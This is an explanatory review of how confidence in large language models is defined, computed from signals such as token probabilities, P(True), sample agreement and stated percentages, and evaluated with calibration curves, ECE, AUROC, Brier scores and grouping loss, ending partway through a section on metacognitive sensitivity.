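# Confidence in Large Language Models as a Probability of Being Correct: How It Is Computed and How to Evaluate It

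## What confidence means and which signals are read as confidence

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that generate text by repeatedly predicting how a passage continues. Their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones, so developers and users want each answer to come with a confidence, the probability that the answer is correct. If this probability were reliable, users would know which answers to check, and a system could pass a doubtful question to a stronger model or a human expert, or withhold its answer.

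*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as the probability that a model's own answer is correct. Suppose a model is asked who directed *Fight Club* and answers "David Fincher" with 80% confidence. The 80% applies to that one answer to that one question. But Fincher did direct the film, so the answer is correct, and no fact about the film corresponds to the 80%. The definition leaves open what sort of probability this is, and researchers work with at least three sorts.

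### Three readings of one percentage

One can read the 80% as a frequency, meaning that about 80 in every 100 answers to which the same procedure assigns 80% are correct. If they are, researchers call the procedure calibrated. Read this way, the claim is about a group of answers, and it can be true for one group of questions but not for another.

The 80% can instead be read as a posterior, the probability that the answer is correct given the model's internal evidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) describes one version in terms of the possible ways the world might be, some in which Fincher was the director and some in which someone else was. The true answer is fixed, but the model's evidence leaves open which of these worlds is the actual one. Confidence is the total probability of the worlds in which the answer is right. It equals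 the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct.

The last reading of confidence is a frequency over repeated samples. LLMs usually pick each word at random, weighted by its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model is asked the same question 100 times, we can count how often it answers "David Fincher", or how often it answers correctly. The two counts are equal if "David Fincher" is the right answer, but they can differ widely if it is wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake 100 times.

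An invented example shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose the model answers "David Fincher" in 60 of 100 runs, and that on 1,000 questions where its leading answer came up about that often, that answer was correct 800 times. Suppose also that the model's internal evidence is strong on 500 of those questions, where it is right 95% of the time, and weak on the other 500, where it is right 65% of the time. The *Fight Club* question is in the strong half. The sample frequency is then 60%, the population frequency 80% and the posterior 95%, and all three correctly describe the same answer. The posterior here is also a frequency, but only over the questions where the model's internal evidence is strong.

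Matta and colleagues observe that work based on repeated sampling usually assumes, without saying so, that the spread of a model's answers matches its uncertainty about the world. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness. Nothing in how a model generates text guarantees that it holds. The model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it computes, and an operator can turn off this randomness by always taking the most likely word. Kumaran and colleagues note that a deterministic model computes identical scores from identical inputs. Without random sampling, the model would answer "David Fincher" 100 times out of 100, even if it had little evidence for that answer.

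### What confidence in an answer is not

The spread of a model's answers is a property of the question as a whole rather than of any one answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, imagine 100 runs that give David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. Entropy, the standard measure of spread, increases as answers scatter more widely, and is about 1.6 bits here. If the 60 runs that didn't give Fincher each gave a different name, entropy would rise to about 4.5 bits, though Fincher's share would stay the same. Entropy is also a single figure for the whole question, so it cannot rank "Fincher" above "Tarantino". *Confidence over Time* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence, which concerns one specific response, from the usual categories of uncertainty, which concern ambiguity in the task itself (aleatoric)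 or gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic).

People also confuse confidence in an answer with the chance that the model can solve the question. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first response-level confidence and the second query-level confidence. It judges query-level confidence against the model's capability on the question, meaning its expected accuracy, or the share of correct answers if the model ran on the question indefinitely. In the example with 40 Fincher answers, capability is 40%. If a particular run produced "Quentin Tarantino", capability would still be 40%, but a good estimate of confidence in that answer would be close to zero.

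In practice, a model's expected accuracy on a question can differ widely from the correctness of a single answer. Yang and colleagues estimated expected accuracy from 100 runs per question. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on the trivia set TriviaQA, both right and wrong single answers came from questions with expected accuracies anywhere between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues also prove that the ideal confidence depends on which target is used. They measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and its target, where lower is better. The ideal confidence against single answers is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, while against capability it is the expected accuracy. The two scores differ by exactly the variance in correctness from run to run. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 scores 0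 against capability but an average of 0.24 against single answers, entirely because correctness varies between runs.

Only someone with the answer key can reach the ideal of 1 or 0. An estimator with partial evidence does best on the same score by reporting the posterior probability that the answer is correct, given that evidence. An 80% confidence for a single answer is therefore still sensible to want.

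When a model writes "It was definitely David Fincher", a reader will take "definitely" as a sign of confidence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call such phrases epistemic markers and distinguish them from the strength of the underlying belief. "I am certain" is appropriate only when that belief is strong, and experiments are needed to determine whether a given model's wording meets this standard.

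### What "correct" requires

All of this assumes that a person or program can mark answers right or wrong. Matta and colleagues assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, so "Fincher" and "David Fincher" count as one answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, defines correctness as accepted truth in the wider world, meaning truth according to humans. In an experiment, then, confidence is a prediction of whether the grader will mark an answer correct. If the grader rejects one in ten right answers, a model that is always right will appear 90% accurate.

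The question also has to be unambiguous. "Who wrote *Fight Club*?" has two defensible answers, since Chuck Palahniuk wrote the novel and Jim Uhls wrote the screenplay. An answer key that lists only one will mark the other wrong. Low confidence in either name might reflect uncertainty about whether the question refers to the novel or the film, rather than about who wrote each.

### How a model arrives at an answer

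A model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers the previous layer produced for each token and computes new ones that incorporate more of the surrounding text. These intermediate numbers are called activations. From the final activations, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

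A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. If there are only two tokens, logits of 3 and 1 give 88% and 12%. Logits of 10 and 8 give the same probabilities, because only the difference between the logits matters. An operator can divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the two-token example, a temperature of 2 softens the split to 73% and 27%, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to 98% and 2%. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing first "David" and then "Fincher".

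Training shapes the network's logits in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts billions of internal parameters until the model's probabilities come close to the way text in a vast collection continues. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, for instance by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the original model's parameters to make outputs with high predicted ratings more likely. After post-training, a token's probability is no longer simply an estimate of how text continues, so its connection with correctness needs to be checked again.

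### Four signals and how to obtain them

**Answer-token probability** is the softmax probability of the token or tokens that make up the answer. It suits multiple choice best. Kadavath and colleagues labeled the options with letters, so each answer was a single token whose probability they could read directly. Kumaran and colleagues use logits, the scores before the softmax, and subtract the logit of one answer from that of its rival. The sign of the difference shows which answer the model prefers, and its size shows how strongly. The probability of a free-text answer is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If "David" has a probability of 90% and "Fincher" after "David" has 95%, "David Fincher" has about 86%. This figure is too low as a measure of confidence in the answer, because some of the probability goes to other wordings, such as "Fincher"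 alone or "The director was David Fincher".

**P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for open-ended questions. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then presents the question with that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The experimenter reads the probability of "True", which Matta and colleagues divide by the combined probability of "True" and "False". In the 2022 work, with models of up to 52 billion parameters, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and it was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but less so without them. The models tended to find their own answers too plausible, and showing them several of their other attempts first helped. The models had no way to distinguish their own text from text someone else had supplied, so P(True)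 measures confidence in a proposed answer regardless of its source.

The same study trained a companion signal, P(IK), for "I know". It predicts from the question alone whether an answer drawn from the model will be correct, and would now be called a query-level signal. The name "P(True)" can mislead, because Yang and colleagues use it for a version that shows the model only the question and asks whether it can answer. Like P(IK), that version estimates capability.

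**Agreement across samples** can be measured without access to logits. Matta and colleagues run the model 16 times on a question, discard refusals, and have a judge model group the answers that mean the same thing. An answer whose meaning is shared by 12 of 16 gets a confidence of 75%. This method requires 16 runs instead of one, and the result depends on the operator's settings. Keeling and Street give the example of top-p sampling, which limits the model to the most likely tokens. If the limit is tight enough, almost any model's answers will agree with each other.

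**Verbal confidence** is the confidence a model states when asked. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces one such prompt in full. The prompt includes the question, the four options and the model's earlier answer, tells the model not to reason, and asks for one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). Because the reply is generated text, a second run may give a different class when tokens are sampled randomly.

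These procedures can give very different results for the same model. Matta and colleagues asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open model that reasons before it answers, 1,500 factual questions. Verbal confidence and P(True) stayed near certainty for both right and wrong answers, while agreement scores ranged across the whole scale.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

Calling a model confident suggests that it believes a claim to some degree. Philosophers call this degree of belief a credence. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to LLMs mostly mean it literally. These researchers often say they want honest models, whose reports match their internal state, and that aim makes little sense if the confidence number is only a convenient output. Keeling and Street consider it plausible but unproven that LLMs have credences. Some evidence comes from probes, simple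 classifiers that use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. But an internal state can carry information about truth without being a belief (a desire that correlated with the truth would also carry it), and a true-or-false signal doesn't show that the model believes claims to different degrees.

Keeling and Street's more practical worry is that the usual techniques might miss credences even if models have them. A stated percentage is randomly sampled from the model's output distribution. Agreement among sampled answers changes with the temperature and sampling method. Keeling and Street accept that sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a non-arbitrary choice, but they find no account of why credences should show up in the spread of answers. Token probabilities apply to tokens rather than to propositions,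 which are what credences are about.

Keeling and Street try to define a model's credence in terms of its token probabilities. The simplest definition equates its credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability it gives "Yes" when asked whether he did. This fails because "sure" and "absolutely" also mean yes. Adding up the probabilities of all affirmative tokens fails too, since some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". Dividing that sum by the total probability of affirmatives and denials removes "triangle", but it also removes "probably" and "unsure", which do express an attitude to the claim. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

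Hofweber and colleagues defend almost exactly the ratio that Keeling and Street reject. They define a model's credence in a proposition as the probability that it assents to "Is it the case that…?" divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. If the model assents with probability 70% and dissents with probability 10%, its credence is 87.5%. They deliberately exclude epistemic markers, arguing that "I am quite sure of it" combines an assent with a comment on the speaker's own state, and that only the assent should count. This argument is persuasive for "quite sure" but less so for "probably", which is harder to separate into an assent and a comment. The account also still depends on wording, because its definition uses one particular question.

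Hofweber and colleagues also limit their account to the beliefs that a model's answers reveal, so it fails for a model that can lie. They doubt that a model with only pre-training has beliefs at all, because the function of its internal states is to predict text, whether or not the text is true. They think post-training that rewards truthfulness could change this by making truth part of that function.

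A more recent reply, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), starts from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then inferred one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions, and in the best models a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses.

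This weakens the complaint that a single stated percentage is too random to mean anything, at least for strong models on yes-or-no questions. It does not show that the hidden number is accurate, since a model can act consistently on a mistaken belief. It also leaves open whether the belief belongs to the model or only to one line of reasoning. In two models that wrote out reasoning first, about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. As Smolin and Wilder concede, a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

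Coherence is the harder test for attributing credences to models. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites 2025 work by Freedman and Toni in which the credences that models reported broke basic axioms of probability. People also break these axioms, as Smolin and Wilder point out, and few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

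Much of the work on confidence can proceed without settling whether models have credences. The two frequency readings don't involve belief, and the posterior reading requires only internal evidence that bears on the answer. Matta and colleagues treat credence as a standard to measure models against and do not assume that any model has one. A model could be calibrated because it imitates a calibrated speaker, a possibility that Keeling and Street take from the research literature. Its 80% would still be useful to someone deciding whether to look up the director of *Fight Club*, but it would not be evidence that the model was reporting its own state honestly.

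## What a calibration curve measures and what it misses

If a confidence of 80% means that 80 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are correct, anyone with an answer key can check it by counting. A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots the share of correct answers at each level of confidence.

### How to build the curve

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes how to plot a calibration curve. A researcher runs a model on a set of questions and records each answer's confidence and whether the answer is correct. Few answers share exactly the same confidence, so the researcher sorts them into bins by confidence, for example ten bins that are each ten percentage points wide, and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points lie on the diagonal where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence,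 and points above it show underconfidence.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and we sort its answers into three bins by confidence. The top bin has 100 answers with an average confidence of 96%, and 84 of them (84%) are right. The middle bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 75%, and 45 of them (75%) are right. The bottom bin has 40 answers with an average confidence of 55%, and 26 of them (65%) are right. The gaps between average confidence and accuracy are 12, 0 and 10 percentage points.

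The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number. It is the average gap, weighted by the share of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Here that gives 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08. Guo and colleagues also report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error (0.12 in this example), for uses where confidence that is badly wrong in even one range could do harm.

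ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy over the whole test. The example model has an average confidence of 81.5% and an accuracy of 77.5%, so it is overconfident by 4 points. That is half its ECE, because underconfidence in the bottom bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the top one.

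### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two categories. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that this was no longer true. On a standard set of images from 100 categories, the average confidence of a five-layer network designed in 1998 closely matched its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They suggest this overconfidence arises because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still improve its score by pushing the probabilities of those answers closer to 100%.

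A one-number correction called temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of the datasets tested. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and uses a separate set of questions with known answers to choose a number *T*. Dividing every logit by *T* should make the probabilities fit those answers as closely as possible. The temperature setting for sampling text uses the same arithmetic, but here the researcher divides the logits only to compute a confidence, so the model's answers stay the same.

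With two possible answers, the calculation needs only the answer-logit difference (LD), the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. The confidence in the preferred answer is

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−|LD| ÷ T))

If LD is 2 and *T* is 1, the confidence is 88%. If *T* is 4.1, the exponent shrinks from 2 to about 0.49 and the confidence falls to 62%. The 62% figure is better if answers with an LD of about 2 are right 62% of the time. Kumaran and colleagues compute confidence from answer logits this way. They choose *T* to minimize ECE on one group of trials and then measure calibration on 2,000 other trials for each task.

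Dividing LD by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so the preferred answer stays the same, and so does the ranking of answers by confidence. An answer with an LD of 6 has a confidence of 99.8% at *T* = 1 and 81% at *T* = 4.1, each higher than the confidence of the answer with an LD of 2 at the same *T*. In the two-answer case, temperature scaling therefore makes the confidence values more realistic but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

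A single temperature also can't correct every calibration curve. If answers with an LD of 6 are right 95% of the time, the temperature that suits an LD of 2 makes their confidence 14 points too low. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases from raw score to observed accuracy, so it can lower confidence in one range and raise it in another. This flexibility also makes it more likely to fit chance variation, and it needs more data.

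### Two models with perfect curves

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Model X gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Model Y gives 600 answers a confidence of 95%, and 570 of them are right. It gives the other 400 a confidence of 32.5%, and 130 of them are right. Every point on both calibration curves lies on the diagonal, and both models have an ECE of zero. But Model X's confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, while checking Model Y's 400 low-confidence answers would catch 270 of its 300 mistakes.

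AUROC measures this difference. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model Y's 700 right and 300 wrong answers make 210,000 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 153,900 of them, the two tie in 52,200, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3,900. Model Y's AUROC is (153,900 + 26,100) ÷ 210,000, or about 0.86. Every pair is a tie in Model X, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

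AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, which ECE doesn't measure, so AUROC can't show whether the percentages are accurate. If Model Y halved all its confidences, to 47.5% and 16.25%, its AUROC would still be 0.86 but the percentages would be badly wrong.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, responds to both faults. For Model X it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For Model Y it is about 0.116. When all the answers in a bin share one confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

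Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, also weighted by bin size. It is high when the model separates answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, so it depends only on the share of answers that are right.

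| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.094 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.116 |

For Model Y, resolution is 0.6 × (0.95 − 0.70)² + 0.4 × (0.325 − 0.70)², or about 0.094, which accounts for the whole difference between the two Brier scores. ECE tracks only the reliability part, so choosing a model by ECE alone can mean choosing the much less useful one. Suppose Model Y stated 99% confidence instead of 95% on its 600 strong answers. Its ECE would rise to 0.024, worse than Model X's, but its Brier score would rise only from 0.116 to 0.117, still far below Model X's.

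### Groups hidden inside a bin

Even a model with good resolution can have bins that mix very different kinds of answer. Suppose a model gives 80% to 1,000 answers, half about geography and half about chemistry. If 95% of the geography answers and 65% of the chemistry answers are right, accuracy in the bin is 80% and the curve shows perfect calibration at that point. The two halves of the *Fight Club* example had the same accuracies but differed in the strength of the model's internal evidence, whereas these differ in topic, which a user can see. Someone who relied on the 80% would expect 20 mistakes per 100 answers on either topic, but would find 35 in chemistry and 5 in geography.

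*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies the error that such mixing causes, called grouping loss. The paper distinguishes an answer's confidence, the accuracy among all answers with that confidence, and the true probability that this particular answer is correct. The expected Brier score is the sum of three losses. Calibration loss, also called reliability, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Grouping loss is the average squared gap between that accuracy and the true probabilities of the individual answers. Irreducible loss is what would remain if every answer's confidence equaled its true probability.

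In the geography and chemistry example, the accuracy on each subject differs from the shared 80% confidence by 15 points, so the grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. If the model gave 95% to its geography answers and 65% to its chemistry answers, its Brier score would fall by that amount, from 0.16 to 0.1375. Temperature scaling can't achieve this in the two-answer case, and neither can any other correction that uses only the confidence, because answers that start with the same confidence still have the same confidence after the correction.

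If a model always gives the same answer to a factual question, that answer is either right or wrong, so its true probability of being correct is 0 or 1. On this strict definition, any calibrated confidence between 0 and 1 involves grouping loss. In practice, this loss matters to the extent that a user or program could predict the variation in correctness from information available in advance, such as the topic.

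Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on grouping loss without knowing the true probabilities. They take answers with similar confidence and use a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, to divide them into regions according to the network's internal activations. They then measure accuracy in each region on data not used to build the tree. If accuracy differs between regions by more than chance would explain, the answers must include groups with different accuracy. The true grouping loss may be larger, because each region can also contain such groups.

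Their language test used BART, an older language model, to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic. They found grouping loss on five topics that were not in BART's task training, even after recalibration, but found no evidence of it on the five topics that were. Image classifiers also had much more grouping loss on paintings, toys and origami than on ordinary photographs. A good calibration curve on familiar material is therefore weak evidence about a model's confidence on unfamiliar material.

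Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for the same problem in models that generate answers. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and computed confidence from the agreement among repeated answers. The overall curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Answers were also better calibrated for famous people than for obscure ones.

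For questions about who composed a piece of music, ordinary recalibration with isotonic regression cut Mistral-7B's calibration loss from 3.84 to 0.18, but grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14 (both losses are multiplied by 100). Grouping loss can rise because isotonic regression fits a step function, which can give the same score to answers that previously had different ones, making the groups larger. When Chen and colleagues divided the questions into groups with a decision tree and recalibrated each group separately, their estimate of grouping loss fell to zero. This method showed no advantage on open-ended questions with long answers, and Mistral-7B had almost no measurable grouping loss to remove on questions about company founders.

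An overall calibration curve can also hide differences between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages. A stricter standard, called multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medicine is on the list, users can trust the scores on average across medical questions. But someone has to write the list, and it may omit the group with the worst calibration.

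*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method for finding miscalibrated groups of questions without specifying the groups in advance. For each answer, the method computes an error by subtracting the confidence from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It then trains a small network to place questions with similar errors near each other, and averages the errors in each neighborhood. A negative average indicates overconfidence, and a positive one underconfidence. On an artificial dataset with three clusters whose errors canceled out on the overall curve, the method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

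They applied the method to 12 base models (models without post-training) on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06. These regions held 41% of the test examples on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression improved overall calibration, but their effect within regions was less consistent, and they often made well-calibrated regions worse. In the other 30 combinations the gap was below 0.06, so a good overall curve is not always misleading. The results don't show how common such regions are in the post-trained models that most people use.

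### The same model on different tests

A calibration curve also depends on which questions are in the test, so it can change even when the model doesn't. Suppose Model X, which assigns 70% confidence to every answer, gets 50% of the questions right on a hard test and 90% right on an easy one. It is 20 points overconfident on the hard test and 20 points underconfident on the easy one. On an equal mixture of the two, it is perfectly calibrated.

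Real models behave partly like this. In May 2026, Michael and colleagues published a preregistered study, meaning that they had committed to their main analyses in advance. They asked 11 models from 2024 and 2025 to state a probability for their answers. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy 79%, but the 9-point gap conceals large differences between tests. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, illustrate the range:

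| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 97% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Reading comprehension (SAT-EN) | 93% | 79% | 0.15 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 85% | 93% | 0.08 |
| Life expectancy (LifeEval) | 55% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Logic puzzles (LSAT-AR) | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |

GPT-4o was underconfident on the two easiest tests and overconfident by 50 points on the hardest. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. But difficulty doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's overconfidence, which was greater on the trivia than on the life expectancy questions, where its accuracy was much lower.

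A model that is almost always near-certain can score well on calibration if the test is easy enough that it rarely makes mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, got 96.5% of the logic puzzles right with an average confidence of 98%, for an ECE of 0.01. On the trivia, its average confidence was 99%, but only 85% of its answers were right, and its ECE was 0.15.

Calibration may differ between tests because of their difficulty or because of some other feature of their questions. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is told a person's sex and minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, confidence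 was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the one-year to the 20-year margin, the actual probability rose by about 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46.

This supports the explanation that Michael and colleagues favor, regression to the mean. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones even without any special tendency toward overconfidence. The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. The correlation between their stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94, against 0.48 for the six chat models. The confidence of Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, hardly changed with difficulty.

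Some of that advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated judge found strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific values from the tables in about 71% of their answers. The hard-easy effect persisted when Michael and colleagues kept only answers with no sign of such use, but that left only 45 and 35 answers for those two models.

The format of a question also affects ECE. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on three sets of factual questions. Without answer options, the model's ECE was 0.450 on the deliberately hard SimpleQA (35% correct), 0.315 on the moderately hard FaVIQ, and 0.071 on TriviaQA (90% correct). When the model was given four options, one of them correct, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose to 73% and its ECE fell to 0.037. On TriviaQA, where it had little room to improve, ECE rose slightly, to 0.083.

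Chhikara presents answer options as a way to reduce overconfidence, by analogy with people who become less sure when they consider alternatives. But much of the gain on SimpleQA could come from higher accuracy. Including the right answer among the options makes the task easier, so accuracy rises toward a confidence that was already high. Either way, the same model can look well or badly calibrated on the same questions, depending on how the researcher asks them.

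Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated, or that a correction makes it so, therefore needs to name the questions and the format. Guo and colleagues assume that the questions used to fit a temperature come from the same population as those the model will later face. A temperature fitted on TriviaQA may leave the model far too confident on SimpleQA.

### Errors that binning introduces

Binning can make the measured calibration error too small or too large. Wide bins hide errors that cancel out when averaged. Suppose a bin from 80% to 90% contains equal numbers of answers at 81% and 89% confidence. If the answers at 81% are right 89% of the time and the answers at 89% are right 81% of the time, average confidence and average accuracy are both 85%, so the gap is zero even though every confidence is off by 8 points. *VOLTA* (2026) describes work from 2019 that found temperature scaling and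 a related method less well calibrated than earlier reports had claimed.

Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They hold fewer answers, so chance can make a perfectly calibrated model appear miscalibrated. If a bin holds 25 answers, each with a true 80% chance of being right, its accuracy will differ from 80% by about 6 points on average, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error. With 2,500 answers in the bin, the average gap shrinks to about 0.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's ECE of 0.01 on the logic puzzles comes from only 86 questions, where a single extra mistake would lower accuracy by more than a point. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.50 on the same questions is far too large to be due to chance.

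Binning can also falsely suggest hidden groups. If answers at 81% and 89% confidence are each perfectly calibrated, their accuracies differ only because their confidences do, but putting them in one bin makes the difference look like grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning raises grouping loss and lowers calibration loss, and they subtract an estimate of the excess grouping loss.

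Language models tend to state round numbers, which complicates binning. On LifeEval, 91% of the chat models' stated confidences were multiples of 5%, so many answers fall exactly on the boundary between two bins. Guo and colleagues put a confidence of exactly 90% in the lower bin, while Michael and colleagues put it in the upper one. Michael and colleagues also give 100% its own bin, which separates claims of complete certainty from those of 95%.

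Smooth ECE, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use, has no hard bin boundaries, so researchers don't have to choose where to put them. It averages the errors of answers with similar confidences and gives the closest ones the most weight. But it still mixes geography answers with chemistry answers, so it doesn't reduce grouping loss.

### What a calibrated score leaves open

Larger samples, smoother estimates and finer groups improve the comparison between confidence and outcomes, but they can't show how the model arrived at its confidence. Suppose a model's score depended only on how often the names in a question had appeared in its training text. Questions about familiar names are often easier, so accuracy would tend to rise with the score. A researcher could fit a step function from score to accuracy and get percentages that were calibrated on similar questions, even though the score didn't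 reflect the evidence for one answer over another. On questions about obscure details of famous people's lives, the score would stay high while accuracy fell.

Kumaran and colleagues call such a score a heuristic and contrast it with a normative one, which contains the evidence needed to work out the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Both kinds of score can predict correctness, and both can be calibrated by rescaling, so they treat a good calibration curve only as a basic check on answer logits. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidences are logically consistent with each other. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that common ways of reducing calibration error left such inconsistencies unchanged.

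For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter where a confidence score comes from, as long as new questions resemble the test questions. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models* reports that single-token probabilities in mathematical reasoning can be poorly calibrated and bunched near the top of the scale, but that recalibration can recover useful information from poorly calibrated estimates.

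The main benefit of calibration is that the percentages can be used directly in decisions. Suppose it costs $1 to have an expert check an answer, the expert catches every mistake, and a mistake that slips through costs $10. Checking is worthwhile whenever confidence is below 90%. A company using Model X would therefore check all 1,000 answers, at a cost of $1,000. With Model Y, it would check only the 400 answers at 32.5% and let 30 mistakes through, for a total of $700. Checking nothing would cost $3,000 with either model. Because both models are calibrated, following the rule gives the cheapest policy that their confidences allow, and Model Y's higher resolution makes its policy $300 cheaper than Model X's.

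## Tests of confidence beyond calibration

Model X in the previous section had a perfect calibration curve even though it gave every answer a confidence of 70%. Other tests check for more than calibration. Psychologists measure how well people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, decision theorists score a probability by what someone gains from acting on it, and probability theory requires related probabilities to be consistent with each other. We can also test language models in a way that suits few other predictors, by rewording a question or an answer and checking whether the confidence changes when it should.

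### Skill at the task and skill at spotting one's own mistakes

AUROC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, distinguishes Model X from Model Y. But it mixes skill at the task with metacognitive sensitivity, which is skill at telling a model's own right answers from its wrong ones and depends heavily on task skill. A model with strong evidence on most questions makes its mistakes on the few where the evidence is weak, so its mistakes are easy to spot. If the evidence is weak on every question, right and wrong answers are hard to tell apart.

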